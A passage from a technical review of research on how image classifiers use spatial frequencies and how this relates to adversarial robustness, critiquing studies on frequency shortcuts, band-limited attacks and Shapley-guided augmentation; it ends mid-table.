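The attack pushes the two classes together, so the boundary must cut through one of them. Cutting through the wide class misclassifies fewer points, because its examples are more thinly spread. Adversarial training lowers the average error under attack from 25% to 23% by misclassifying more of this harder class. The two classes, which were almost equally vulnerable before training, become very unequal.

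This example has no frequencies, so unequal robustness doesn't require a difference in high-frequency use. The difficulty of telling classes apart could also cause both the high-frequency values and the poor robustness that Chen and colleagues measured. Cats and dogs have similar shapes, so a network may need fine detail such as fur to tell them apart, and the same similarity would make them hard to protect. High-frequency values would then predict poor robustness without causing it. Both explanations could be true if similar classes are hard to protect because the details that separate them are fragile.

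The published results can't settle this. One check would be to compare classes with similar error rates in the standard network and see whether those with larger high-frequency values still do worse after adversarial training. Another would be to repeat the correlation with low-frequency values. If it were just as strong, the classes would differ in how strongly the network responds to any filtering, and high frequencies would have no special role.

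### Frequency shortcuts

Research on frequency shortcuts gives stronger evidence that networks use different frequencies for different classes. A frequency shortcut is a small set of frequencies that is enough for a network to recognise a particular class. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, looked for these shortcuts in ImageNet-10, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They deleted one frequency at a time from the images of a class, ranked the frequencies by how much each deletion raised the network's loss, and kept only the top 5%.

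A ResNet-18 still recognised 80% of zebras and 80% of Siamese cats from their top frequencies, but no wagons and only 2% of golden retrievers. When the researchers applied the zebra filter to images from the other nine classes, the network classified 12% of them as zebras. With the container-ship filter, it classified 19% of the other images as container ships. The researchers interpret such errors as a sign that the network associates these frequencies with one class. However, the filter may produce ship-like or stripe-like patterns in any picture, or the network may assign strange images to a default class. A ResNet-18 trained on pictures with altered textures classified 55% of the other images as Siamese cats when the Siamese-cat filter was applied.

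Deleting frequencies one at a time can miss those that matter only in combination. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, tested random combinations instead. They started with large patches of the spectrum, kept the combinations with the lowest loss for each class, and searched within those using smaller patches. The final sets again contained about 5% of the frequencies, but many of them worked much better:

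| Class | Recognised from frequencies ranked singly | Recognised from frequencies found in combination |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner | 8% | 88% |
| Ox | 2% | 90% |
| Frog | 14% | 78% |
| Container ship | 54% | 76% |
| Siamese cat | 80% | 98% |
| Zebra | 80% | 70% |
| Wagon | 0% | 0% |

The faster search made it possible to examine all thousand ImageNet classes. The next table shows the number of classes in which a network recognised more than a given share of images using about 5% of the frequencies. CCT combines convolutions with a transformer.

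| Network | More than 10% recognised | More than 50% recognised | More than 90% recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 343 | 22 | 1 |
| ResNet-50 | 421 | 33 | 1 |
| ViT-B | 520 | 54 | 1 |
| CCT | 781 | 142 | 3 |

Strong shortcuts are rare, at least among those this search could find. The researchers limited the number of combinations to keep the search to about nine days per network, and a longer search would probably have found more shortcuts. The two ResNets had the fewest shortcut classes, so convolution isn't the cause of the shortcuts.

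The one class above 90% for ResNet-18 was "window screen". The network recognised 66% of its complete images but 94% of the filtered ones, so the other 95% of the spectrum apparently made some images harder to recognise. This resembles the negative components that Chen and colleagues describe, but the cause could be simpler. If the filter left a grid-like pattern on every picture, the network would answer "window screen" whatever the picture showed. The 2025 study measured only how many images of the right class the network recognised, so its results don't rule this out.

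Under a one-step attack limited to 4/255, the four networks did better on classes with shortcuts than on the others, so depending on a few frequencies doesn't necessarily make a class easy to attack. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio suggest that such attacks barely alter the textures that make up most shortcuts. But the networks also did better on these classes without an attack, which may account for some of the advantage. The networks did worse on the shortcut classes in cartoons, paintings and other renditions, which lack the usual textures.

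These results are compatible with the class correlation on CIFAR-10, because a shortcut can include low frequencies and the two studies measure different things. With about 15% of the frequencies, a ResNet-18 recognised 86% of birds but 48% of dogs, although Chen and colleagues place both classes among those with large high-frequency values. When the researchers repeated the search for airplanes, it found different sets of frequencies, with stripes in different directions but a similar appearance, so the network can evidently recognise the same class from several sets.

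An experiment with artificial images shows that the data can determine which frequencies a network learns first. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues made four datasets of four classes each. In each dataset, one class contained waves from a single quarter of the spectrum, from the lowest quarter in the first dataset to the highest in the fourth. A ResNet-18 always learned this class first, even when it contained only the highest frequencies. Networks trained on photographs often learn low frequencies first, but here the network first learned the most distinctive band. Real classes also differ in their frequencies. Pictures of zebras have more energy at middle and high frequencies than pictures from most other ImageNet-10 classes, and pictures of hummingbirds have less at almost every frequency. The network learned both classes early.

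Groups within a task can differ too. *Frequency Matters* (2025) measured how much face-recognition models depended on each frequency band for people of different ethnicities. Low frequencies were the most important for every group, especially for African faces, while higher frequencies mattered more for Asian faces than for the others. The differences between groups were largest in the two lowest bands and were mostly larger in models with a stronger ethnic bias.

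## Do adversarial attacks work mainly through high frequencies?

On CIFAR-10, the high-frequency part of adversarial noise does more damage to a standard network than the low-frequency part. On ImageNet, attacks succeed in almost any frequency band, and low-frequency noise often does more damage than high-frequency noise. So whether attackers mainly target high frequencies, as Wang, Yang and colleagues claimed when they introduced Occluded Frequency, depends on the dataset. Chen and colleagues tested the claim on CIFAR-10 by splitting adversarial noise into parts, but the parts differ in size, so the result is hard to interpret.

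### Attacking with part of the noise

Chen and colleagues attacked a standard ResNet-18, computed the Fourier transform of the noise $\delta$, and kept only the components in a chosen set $S$:

$$\delta_S=\mathcal F^{-1}\big(\sigma_S\odot\mathcal F(\delta)\big)$$

They then added $\delta_S$ to the original image and counted the errors for four sets. Two sets depend on the image's Shapley values, one keeping the noise on components with positive values and the other on components with negative values. The other two keep the noise on low frequencies (below 40% of the maximum) and high frequencies (above 60%).

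The network made almost no errors on the original images but misclassified almost all of them when the full noise was added. Noise on the positive components alone caused nearly as many errors as the full noise, and many more than noise on the negative components. High-frequency noise caused more errors than low-frequency noise. The pattern was the same for a VGG16.

*Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) uses an equivalent design. It combines the frequencies below a boundary in the attacked image with the remaining frequencies of the original, which is the same as adding only the low-frequency part of the noise to the original. It moves the boundary in steps, so the result doesn't depend on a single choice of boundary.

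Both designs measure the effect of one frequency band of a noise pattern by itself. Because the attack optimized the pattern as a whole, that band may do less damage alone than noise designed specifically for it.

### The high set is larger

Here too, Chen and colleagues don't specify how they measure a component's frequency. Under three plausible definitions, the high set contains many more of the 1,024 coefficients of a CIFAR-10 image than the low set does:

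| Measure of frequency | Low set | High set | High set divided by low set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the centre, with the corner as maximum | 253 (25%) | 447 (44%) | 1.8 |
| Distance from the centre, with the edge as maximum | 129 (13%) | 731 (71%) | 5.7 |
| Square rings | 169 (17%) | 663 (65%) | 3.9 |

The difference matters if the noise has similar energy at every frequency. In that case, the last column of the table also gives the ratio of the energies. Yin and colleagues found such an even spread in the noise that fools a standard network. Bernhard, Moellic and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness*, found a similar spread on CIFAR-10.

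Nothing in the paper suggests that Chen and colleagues rescaled the parts to equal energy. Their formulas don't include this step, and the instructions with their released code don't cover this test.

A short calculation shows why energy matters. Let $G$ be the Fourier transform of the loss gradient, which describes how the loss responds to each pixel, and let $\Delta$ be the transform of the noise. For small noise, the loss rises by about

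$$\frac{1}{d_1d_2}\sum_{u,v}\mathrm{Re}\big[\overline{G(u,v)}\,\Delta(u,v)\big].$$

If the noise is proportional to the gradient, $\Delta=cG$, each component raises the loss in proportion to its own energy, $|\Delta(u,v)|^2$. A set of components with 1.8 times the energy of another then raises the loss 1.8 times as much. Real attacks follow the gradient only roughly, because the change to each pixel is limited, and the loss is not linear, but components with more energy should still tend to raise the loss more.

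Error rates can exaggerate the difference. Suppose that every component of the noise raises the loss by the same amount, for a total of 10, and that the rise needed to cause an error is spread evenly from 0 to 5 across images. With the first definition in the table, the low set raises the loss by 2.5 and fools the network on 49% of images, while the high set raises it by 4.4 and fools the network on 87%. This hypothetical network is no more sensitive to high frequencies than to low ones, yet it reproduces the pattern that Chen and colleagues found.

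The extra energy is acceptable for finding where an attack does most of its damage, because the number of fine components is part of the answer. But testing whether a network is more sensitive to a fine wave than to a coarse one requires sets with equal energy. Chen and colleagues conclude from the result that models are more vulnerable at high frequencies, which sounds like a claim about sensitivity.

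The comparison of positive and negative components is probably sounder. If each set held half the noise, both would fool the imaginary network on every image, so a clear gap between them would need another explanation. The real sets may be of similar size, because most components are at high frequencies, where the average Shapley value is close to zero. The patches separate mirrored coefficients, so the two sets may also share some waves at half strength, which would tend to narrow the gap. But Chen and colleagues don't report how much energy each set contained.

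Equalising the noise is straightforward, and the noise test in *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* did so by using the same root-mean-square size in every band. But the choice of what to equalise matters. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness in the Spatial Frequency Domain*, Liao, Yeh and colleagues (2024) limited the change in each frequency coefficient to 0.003 and found that pixels could change by up to 0.122, or 31 brightness levels. The same limit applied directly to pixels would allow a change of less than one level.

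### Attacks confined to low frequencies

If attacks needed high frequencies, adversarial noise without them would fail. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (Guo, Frank and Weinberger, 2018) tested this by restricting an attack on an ImageNet network to lower and lower frequencies. The table converts the paper's frequency limits to cycles per image and its average squared error to brightness levels, assuming pixel values run from 0 to 1.

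| Finest wave in the noise, along each axis | Share of the components | Successful attacks | Typical change per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 cycles (no restriction) | All | 100% | 1.3 levels |
| About 14 cycles | 1/64 | 100% | 2.1 levels |
| About 7 cycles | 1/256 | 95.5% | 3.2 levels |
| About 3.5 cycles | 1/1,024 | 56% | 3.2 levels |

When the noise was restricted to the coarsest 1/64 of the components, it had to be only 1.6 times as strong. In the linear approximation, the strength needed is inversely proportional to the size of the gradient over the permitted components. If the network were equally sensitive to all components, the noise would have had to be 8 times as strong. The factor of 1.6 implies that the coarse components account for about 40% of the squared gradient, so this network was much more sensitive to a typical coarse wave than to a typical fine one.

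An experiment with random noise supports this. Guo and colleagues added noise with a fixed total energy to 1,000 ImageNet pictures and varied only its frequencies. A ResNet-50 failed most often when the noise contained only frequencies up to about 14 cycles per image, and least often when it covered the whole spectrum and so was mostly high-frequency. Chen and colleagues, who did not hold energy constant, found the opposite. However, a network may respond differently to random noise than to noise designed to fool it.

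*On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (Sharma, Ding and Brubaker, 2019) compared attacks restricted to equal numbers of low, middle, high or randomly chosen frequency components. When each set contained 18.3% of all components, the low-frequency attack did best in every comparison at the same pixel limit, including on an ImageNet network with standard training. Low-frequency attacks therefore don't succeed simply because a smaller set of waves is easier to search. Using sets of equal size also removes the imbalance in the number of components that affects the test of Chen and colleagues.

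"Low" is a loose label here, because the low-frequency set with 18.3% of the components extends to about 64 cycles per image, beyond the human channel of 28 to 56 cycles. But the low-frequency attack also beat the others with narrower sets, the narrowest of which stopped at about 16 cycles.

Restricting an attack to low frequencies helped only against defended networks; the unrestricted attack worked better against the undefended one. The defended networks, which relied on adversarial training, were about as vulnerable to low-frequency noise as the undefended one. Sharma and colleagues suggest that robustness may be inherently harder to achieve at low frequencies, or that adversarial training may rarely produce low-frequency examples.

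On CIFAR-10, the restriction only weakened the attack, even against an adversarially trained network:

| Components in the noise | Error rate |
|---|---|
| All 1,024 | 54.6% |
| Lowest 256 | 46.4% |
| Lowest 64 | 37.0% |
| Lowest 16 | 26.5% |

Without an attack, this network misclassifies 12.9% of images. If the rates in the table include those errors, the 64 lowest-frequency components (6% of the total) still produce more than half of the errors that the full attack adds. The result fits the low-frequency Shapley values of adversarially trained networks, but it doesn't show how a standard CIFAR-10 network would respond.

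Low-frequency noise is also easier to see. Sharma and colleagues limited pixel changes to 16/255, and at that limit people can notice the noise, although it doesn't change what they think the picture shows. An equal limit on pixel changes therefore doesn't make low-frequency and high-frequency noise equally visible. A successful low-frequency attack shows that a network depends on low frequencies, but the attack may not be the kind of imperceptible change that the high-frequency hypothesis is meant to explain.

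### Why CIFAR-10 gives a different answer

Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) argue in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* that the frequencies of adversarial noise depend on the dataset, so the noise is neither a high-frequency nor a low-frequency phenomenon. They attacked networks trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and TinyImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet) with noise confined to one frequency at a time.

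Attacks on a standard CIFAR-10 network were more successful at higher frequencies, and adversarial training reversed this trend. On the two ImageNet datasets, standard networks were already most responsive to low and middle frequencies, and adversarial training made them more robust across the spectrum without reversing the trend. *Unifying the Harmonic Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Robustness* (Maiya et al., 2022) repeated the finding that only CIFAR-10 networks depend on high frequencies in this way.

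Attacking one frequency at a time avoids the problem of unequal sets, so it is better evidence than the masked-noise test that standard CIFAR-10 networks are especially vulnerable at high frequencies. The separation isn't perfect, because enforcing the pixel limit moves some low-frequency noise into high frequencies. But Maiya and colleagues also measured which frequencies in the noise most affected the output, and found the same difference between datasets under a limit on total energy, which doesn't cause this leakage.

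Image size is another possible explanation. On CIFAR-10, the "high" set of Chen and colleagues begins at about 14 cycles per image if the corner of the spectrum is the maximum frequency, which is roughly where the "low" noise of Guo and colleagues ends. The two studies could therefore be using opposite names for similar frequencies. Image size can't be the whole explanation, because Maiya and colleagues saw similar behaviour when they shrank the ImageNet and TinyImageNet pictures and trained new networks on them. A VGG-16 showed the same differences between datasets.

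Studies may still differ in where they divide low frequencies from high ones. Maiya and colleagues number 64 frequencies, as in the 8-by-8-pixel blocks of JPEG compression. If they analysed the images block by block, their lower half would include stripes that repeat 56 times across a 224-pixel ImageNet image, which most other studies would not call low-frequency.

Training on filtered images may help explain why the datasets differ. Maiya and colleagues trained networks on images with a random 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies removed. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. Removing most of the highest quarter had almost no effect except on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 classes evidently have more usable fine detail, or more detail that can replace missing low frequencies.

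Bernhard and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 with SVHN, a set of house-number photographs that are also 32 pixels wide. When they added single waves of fixed strength, the CIFAR-10 network was sensitive to both low and high frequencies, but the SVHN network only to lower ones. SVHN photographs hold most of their useful information at low frequencies. Image size can't explain the difference between the networks because it is the same in both sets, but their different designs might.

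Bernhard and colleagues also tested whether noise made for one network fools another. Noise made for networks trained only on high frequencies transferred poorly to ordinary networks, especially when the training images contained only the very highest frequencies. They conclude that effective noise can't be confined to high frequencies. But noise made for networks trained only on the lowest frequencies also transferred poorly. Networks trained on filtered images may learn different features from ordinary networks, so poor transfer is weak evidence about which frequencies an attack needs.

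*A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) filtered adversarial noise after it had been generated, much as Chen and colleagues did. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, both the low-frequency and high-frequency parts remained harmful. On Tiny ImageNet, most of the harm came from the low-frequency part. The paper concludes that the spectrum of the noise depends on the dataset and on the frequencies the network relies on most.

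More recent results don't all appear to agree. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that adversarial noise is less concentrated at high frequencies for a standard ImageNet transformer than for a standard CIFAR-10 network. Shao and colleagues found that the power of the noise against ImageNet convolutional networks rises from the lowest frequencies towards the high ones.

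Much of this rise may come from summing the power over all orientations, since higher-frequency rings contain more coefficients. The octave from 56 to 112 cycles has four times as many coefficients as the octave from 28 to 56, so its total power would be larger unless the average power per coefficient fell to a quarter or less. A network can therefore be more sensitive to each low-frequency coefficient even when most of the noise power is at high frequencies, where there are more coefficients.

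### Attacking one band at a time on ImageNet

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *A Fourier Perspective of Feature Extraction and Adversarial Robustness*, attacked chosen frequency bands of ImageNet pictures. Without an attack, their standard network was right 73.2% of the time. The table shows its accuracy when the attack targeted a single band. It also gives the approximate number of coefficients in each band, calculated from the area of the band's ring.

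| Band (cycles per image) | Coefficients | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 700 | 17.5% |
| 15–30 | 2,100 | 4.8% |
| 45–60 | 4,900 | 5.1% |
| 75–90 | 7,800 | 3.0% |
| 105–120 | 8,800 | 6.8% |

An attack confined to any one band can fool the network on most images. Attacks on the band from 15 to 30 cycles do slightly more damage than attacks on the band from 105 to 120, although the lower band has only about a quarter as many coefficients. Under a limit on pixel changes, an attack on a small band can put more energy into each coefficient, so the number of coefficients matters less than it does when someone splits a finished perturbation into bands.

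These attacks leak into other frequencies for the same reason as those of Maiya and colleagues, so the bands are less separate than they appear in the table. Very high success rates can also hide differences between bands. Wani and colleagues similarly found that low-frequency and high-frequency attacks on a vision-language model were both highly effective at a limit of 8/255.

To see how the attacks work, Zhang and colleagues removed high-frequency components from attacked images and restored them step by step. They report that the network's low-frequency features are fairly stable, while attacks in any band disturb its high-frequency features, which then dominate the final decision. They think low-frequency attacks have a wider effect because they disturb features at all frequencies, while high-frequency attacks barely affect the low-frequency features.

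Some of this asymmetry comes from the method. Filtering out the fine waves also removes the noise of a high-frequency attack, so the filtered picture looks almost unharmed. The apparent stability at low frequencies is also hard to judge, because the standard network classifies only 11.4% of unattacked pictures correctly from the waves below 15 cycles, so an attack can't lower its accuracy much. The individual example pictures are more informative because the network recognises them from coarse waves alone, but Zhang and colleagues chose them for that reason.

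Low-frequency noise could plausibly affect how a network responds to fine detail. The rectifiers between the network's layers mix frequencies, so adding a low-frequency wave can change which fine patterns pass through. An attack may therefore add noise at low frequencies but do some of its damage through the network's response to high ones, and measuring the spectrum of the noise alone can't detect this.

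### Can mixed signs explain low-frequency attacks?

Chen and colleagues offer a way to reconcile their result with the success of low-frequency attacks. Influential positive and negative components both occur at every frequency and are more common at low frequencies, so an attacker limited to low frequencies can weaken the positive components and strengthen the negative ones.

Their data show that this is possible but not that it happens. They didn't split low-frequency noise into its positive and negative parts or recompute the Shapley values after a low-frequency attack. Their masked-noise test supports only half of the explanation, because noise on positive components did much more damage than noise on negative ones.

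The explanation doesn't require components with negative Shapley values. Even if every low-frequency component helped the network classify the image correctly, an attacker could succeed by weakening those components or shifting their positions. Low frequencies are already a promising target because their average Shapley values are large and positive.

Mixed signs also can't explain why standard CIFAR-10 networks are more vulnerable to fine waves and ImageNet networks to coarser ones. Having helpful and harmful components at every frequency could at most explain why attacks work in every band, as they largely do on ImageNet. Chen and colleagues counted the signs on CIFAR-10, but the low-frequency attacks they wanted to explain worked best on ImageNet. A better test would be to attack ImageNet pictures at low frequencies, separate the noise by the sign of each component's Shapley value, and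 give both parts the same energy.

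## Does changing which frequencies a network uses make it harder to fool?

Changing which frequencies a network uses has so far made it only slightly harder to fool, and some changes have made it easier. Adversarially trained networks rely mainly on low frequencies and resist attacks better than standard ones, but the training could cause each effect separately. Researchers can test whether frequency use affects robustness by pushing a network towards or away from certain frequencies and then attacking it. Chen and colleagues instead tried a training method that targets harmful components of any frequency.

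### Training on negative components

Their method, Class-wise Shapley value-guided Augmentation (CSA), alters the training images to make them more varied. Chen and colleagues take a component's negative Shapley value as a sign that the network has wrongly associated the component's pattern with another class. Suppose a fur texture in some cat pictures pushes the network towards "dog". Training the network on many more pictures labelled "cat" that contain this texture should correct the error, leaving an attacker one less weakness to exploit.

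For CIFAR-10, the method works as follows:

1. Train a ResNet-18 on ordinary images and compute Shapley values for the first 150 training images in each class. These 1,500 images are 3% of the training set and take about 63 hours on one graphics card.
2. For each of these images, keep the Fourier coefficients with negative values and set the rest to zero. Call the result $p$.
3. Start adversarial training of a new network. For each training image $X$, pick a random $p$ from the same class and add it to the image's spectrum with a weight $\alpha$:

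$$X'=\mathcal F^{-1}\big(\mathcal F(X)+\alpha\,p\big)$$

4. Attack $X'$ within the usual limit of 8/255, and train the network to give the attacked picture its original label.
5. Raise $\alpha$ steadily from 0 at the start of training to 0.5 at the end.

Because the inverse transform is linear, step 3 is equivalent to overlaying the training image with a faint picture made from another image's negative components.

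### How much robustness CSA adds

Chen and colleagues tested CSA with two kinds of adversarial training. One is standard training with PGD attacks. The other, TRADES, balances accuracy on ordinary images against keeping predictions stable under attack. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. "Best" is the best version saved during training, and "final" is the version at the end.

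| Training | Ordinary images, best | Ordinary images, final | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 83.83% | 84.49% | 46.52% | 44.06% |
| PGD with CSA | 81.57% | 82.91% | 47.17% | 46.56% |
| TRADES | 81.23% | 81.71% | 47.94% | 47.74% |
| TRADES with CSA | 80.84% | 81.62% | 48.94% | 49.16% |

With PGD training, CSA raises the final accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.50 points but the best accuracy by only 0.65. The gains differ because of robust overfitting, in which a network keeps improving on its training images but becomes easier to fool on new ones, as often happens late in adversarial training. The ordinary PGD network lost 2.46 points between its best and final versions, while the CSA network lost only 0.61, so about three quarters of the final gain comes from reducing this decline. Saving the network at its peak avoids much of the decline without CSA, so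 0.65 points is the fairer measure of what CSA adds here.

A gain of 0.65 points is also within the range of chance. With 10,000 test images, an accuracy near 47% has a standard error of about 0.5 points, and repeating the training from a different random start would add further variation. Chen and colleagues give a single result for each setting. However, they also tested other networks and CIFAR-100, and the gains are fairly consistent:

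| Network and dataset | Training | AutoAttack gain, best | AutoAttack gain, final | Change on ordinary images, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | PGD | 0.65 | 2.50 | −1.58 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 1.00 | 1.42 | −0.09 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | PGD | 1.36 | 1.54 | −0.41 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 0.85 | 0.97 | +1.37 |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | PGD | 1.75 | 3.06 | +0.20 |
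| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 1.19 | 2.00 | +0.19 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | PGD | 0.00 | 0.83 | −4.66 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 1.63 | 1.30 | +0.54 |

The best accuracy rose in seven of the eight comparisons and stayed the same in the other, with an average gain of about one point, so CSA probably has a small real effect. The accuracy lost on ordinary images varies more. VGG16 with PGD training lost almost five points and gained less than one under attack.

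Other defences have achieved far more. As of April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench, a public ranking of defended networks, had 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.68% on ordinary images. The second entry scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to its defence lowered that to 73.10%. The ranking has changed little recently. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 98 CIFAR-10 networks in it, none newer than 2024.

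The leaders are much larger networks, and the top ten all benefit from extra training on at least 20 million synthetic images, so they are a poor comparison for a ResNet-18. Among the ResNet-18s on the list, one trained with a 2022 augmentation method and no extra images reached 52.48% accuracy under AutoAttack and 85.71% on unaltered images. Both figures are higher than those of any ResNet-18 that Chen and colleagues trained with CSA. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reported that an add-on to an adversarially trained ResNet-18 raised its accuracy against a combination of attacks by 4.99 points.

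Most of the accuracy lost on ordinary images is due to adversarial training. Bunzel reports 93.02% accuracy for a standard ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Chen and colleagues' PGD-trained network scores 8.5 points lower, and adding CSA lowers accuracy by another 1.6 points.

### Would other components work as well?

These results don't show that negative components are the reason for the gain. Laying any faint picture over the training images makes them more varied and harder to memorise, which by itself could reduce robust overfitting. CSA also adds most variety near the end of training, when overfitting is worst. To rule this explanation out, one would have to add other patterns of equal energy in the same way:

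| Pattern added to the training images | What an equal gain would suggest |
|---|---|
| Positive components from the same class | The sign of the Shapley value doesn't matter |
| Random components from the same class | Computing Shapley values is unnecessary |
| Negative components from other classes | Matching the class doesn't matter |

Chen and colleagues report none of these comparisons. The test with positive components would have been easy to run, because their released code saves separate pictures of each image's positive and negative components. The pictures of positive components would need rescaling, since they probably contain more of the strong low frequencies.

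The comparison with other classes would also help check for a possible flaw in the design. Cat patterns are added only to cat pictures, so a network could learn to recognise the 150 cat patterns and read the label from them. That wouldn't help with test pictures, which have no added pattern. The effect can't be severe in general, because accuracy on ordinary images rose in half of the comparisons, but it might explain some of the drops.

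Two other results leave room for doubt about whether the exact components matter. First, VGG16 and WideResNet-28-10 mostly became more robust even though they trained with negative components from a standard ResNet-18. Chen and colleagues conclude that CSA works for any architecture, which could be true if different networks make similar mistakes, but the same result would be expected if the choice of components mattered little. Second, as few as 30 patterns per class were enough for an improvement. They explain this by saying that the negative components of a class are much alike from image to image. This is hard to reconcile with the large differences between images that they report elsewhere, although a class could have common features despite those differences.

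Even with the right controls, CSA would be weak evidence about high frequencies. Negative components occur throughout the spectrum, so the method doesn't push a network towards any particular band. Chen and colleagues also didn't compute Shapley values for the networks they trained with CSA, so it is unknown whether the negative components became less harmful, as the reasoning behind the method implies, or the networks changed which frequencies they use.

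### Taking the high frequencies away

As a more direct test, Chen and colleagues combined TRADES training with Zhang, Jung and Liang's 2019 method for masking the high frequencies of each image. The ResNet-18's best accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 47.94% to 45.47%, and its accuracy on ordinary images fell from 81.23% to 78.14%. If high frequencies were still the main weakness, robustness should have risen.

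The filter lowered accuracy under the 20-step PGD attack by only about half a percentage point, from 51.18% to 50.66%. Testing with PGD alone would therefore have made the filter look nearly harmless. PGD may have been less effective than the four attacks in AutoAttack at finding the filtered network's weaknesses.

The poor result makes sense for a network that adversarial training has already made less reliant on high frequencies, because the filter has little vulnerability left to remove but still removes information. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* supports this explanation. In its experiments, which moved parts of the adversarial noise into ordinary CIFAR-10 images, middle and high frequencies did most of the damage to standard networks, while low and middle frequencies did most of the damage to adversarially trained ones. The paper recommends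 that further work on defences concentrate on the low and middle frequencies.

So the failed filter doesn't refute the claim that high frequencies make standard networks vulnerable. Testing that claim would require filtering the input of a network without adversarial training. Yin and colleagues argued in 2019 that such filtering shouldn't stop a determined attacker either, because a standard network makes mistakes when disturbed at almost any frequency. An attacker who can't use high frequencies can search among the others. They used this argument to explain why several earlier defences based on JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, had failed.

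### Pushing networks towards low frequencies

Shao and colleagues ran the most careful test so far of whether preferring low frequencies makes a network robust. Among ResNet-18s guided to imitate human brain activity, the more robust ones were also more sensitive to waves below 3.5 cycles per image and to the human channel. Across the guided networks and their controls, robustness had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the shift towards these low-frequency waves and 0.98 with the shift towards the human channel.

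Such high correlations suggest that the frequencies a network uses affect how easily it is fooled. To test this, Shao and colleagues trained other ResNet-18s without brain data and pushed them towards particular frequencies. In 30% or 50% of the training pictures, they kept the chosen band intact and scrambled the phases of all the other waves. The scrambled waves kept their original strength, but their positions no longer helped the network recognise objects. They then attacked the networks with PGD at seven strengths, from 1/255 to 7/255, and combined the accuracies into one score.

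Pushing networks towards the human channel made them easier to fool, and a stronger push made this worse. Pushing them towards both the human channel and the coarsest waves, the combination seen in the guided networks, also reduced robustness. Only pushing them towards low frequencies helped, and the gain was small at best. The near-perfect correlation with the human channel was therefore misleading.

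The guided networks had started from pretrained weights, so for a fair comparison Shao and colleagues trained another set of low-frequency networks in nearly the same way. One was trained on pictures in which only the waves below 3.5 cycles usually stayed intact. Its sensitivity shifted towards low frequencies about twice as much as that of the seven guided networks, but it was no more robust than any of them. Another, trained on pictures with various cutoffs, shifted up to four times as much. It was only as robust as the network guided by a visual area called LO, and that network had barely shifted towards low frequencies.

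If low frequencies were the main source of the guided networks' robustness, a larger shift should have produced at least as large a gain. Shao and colleagues conclude that the guided networks' preference is mostly a by-product of learning more brain-like features. Low frequencies probably still contribute, because scrambling only the waves below 3.5 cycles during training made networks easier to fool. Scrambling only the human channel did less harm.

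The experiment could understate the benefit of low frequencies, because a network that trains on many scrambled pictures may classify ordinary ones less well, and every such error also lowers its score under attack. The results also depend on how the network's use of frequencies is changed. When Shao and colleagues filtered out the unwanted frequencies instead of scrambling them, the shifts were less precise and robustness didn't improve. Li and colleagues had made networks more robust by blurring their input with a fixed filter. Shao and colleagues point out that such a filter changes the gradients that PGD needs, so some of that improvement may come from a weaker attack.

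### A smoother network can be easier to attack

Researchers can also change the network instead of the pictures. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* describes experiments with networks that had first learned from captioned pictures and then trained further on CIFAR-10. Simplicity bias is the tendency of a network to learn simple functions, whose output changes only gradually as the input changes. To strengthen it, the researchers replaced the sharp corner in each rectifier with a smooth curve. They measured the effect by blending the low or high frequencies of one image into another and comparing how strongly the network responded. For a ResNet-50, more smoothing raised the ratio of low- to high-frequency sensitivity:

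| Smoothing | Low/high sensitivity | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Accuracy on new photographs | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.59 | 96.0% | 90.2% | 41.2% |
| Slight | 2.01 | 96.2% | 90.9% | 40.7% |
| Moderate | 2.24 | 96.4% | 91.4% | 28.1% |
| Strong | 2.39 | 96.7% | 92.3% | 26.6% |

The new photographs come from CIFAR-10.1, a test set collected later to resemble CIFAR-10. The smoother networks classified them more accurately but did much worse under attack. A vision transformer showed a similar pattern under PGD when the researchers used another method to change its preference for low frequencies. A deeper ResNet-101 improved slightly with the mildest smoothing, from 33.9% to 35.5%, but fell to about 22% with stronger smoothing.

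These figures are better evidence about particular attacks than about worst-case robustness. None of the networks had adversarial training, and standard networks usually get almost nothing right under a well-tuned attack of this size, about 8/255. Without smoothing, the ResNet-50 kept 54% accuracy under a single-step attack but 88% under one that repeats such steps. Repeating the step should do more damage, so at least some of the attacks fell well short of the worst case. Smoothing may simply have made the gradients easier for PGD to follow. The study still shows that a network can become more sensitive to low frequencies, relative to high ones, without gaining any protection against the attacks it faces.

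### Gains against noise, losses in fog

Shifting a network towards low frequencies also affects how well it handles ordinary disturbances that don't come from an attacker, and the effect varies with the disturbance. Yin and colleagues showed this by testing a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 pictures altered by computer in 15 ways, each at five levels of severity. They compared standard training with four alternatives: adding random noise to the training pictures, adversarial training, blurring the input with a low-pass filter, and AutoAugment, which applies a varied mixture of changes to the training pictures.

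| Test pictures | Standard | Noise added | Adversarial | Low-pass filter | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
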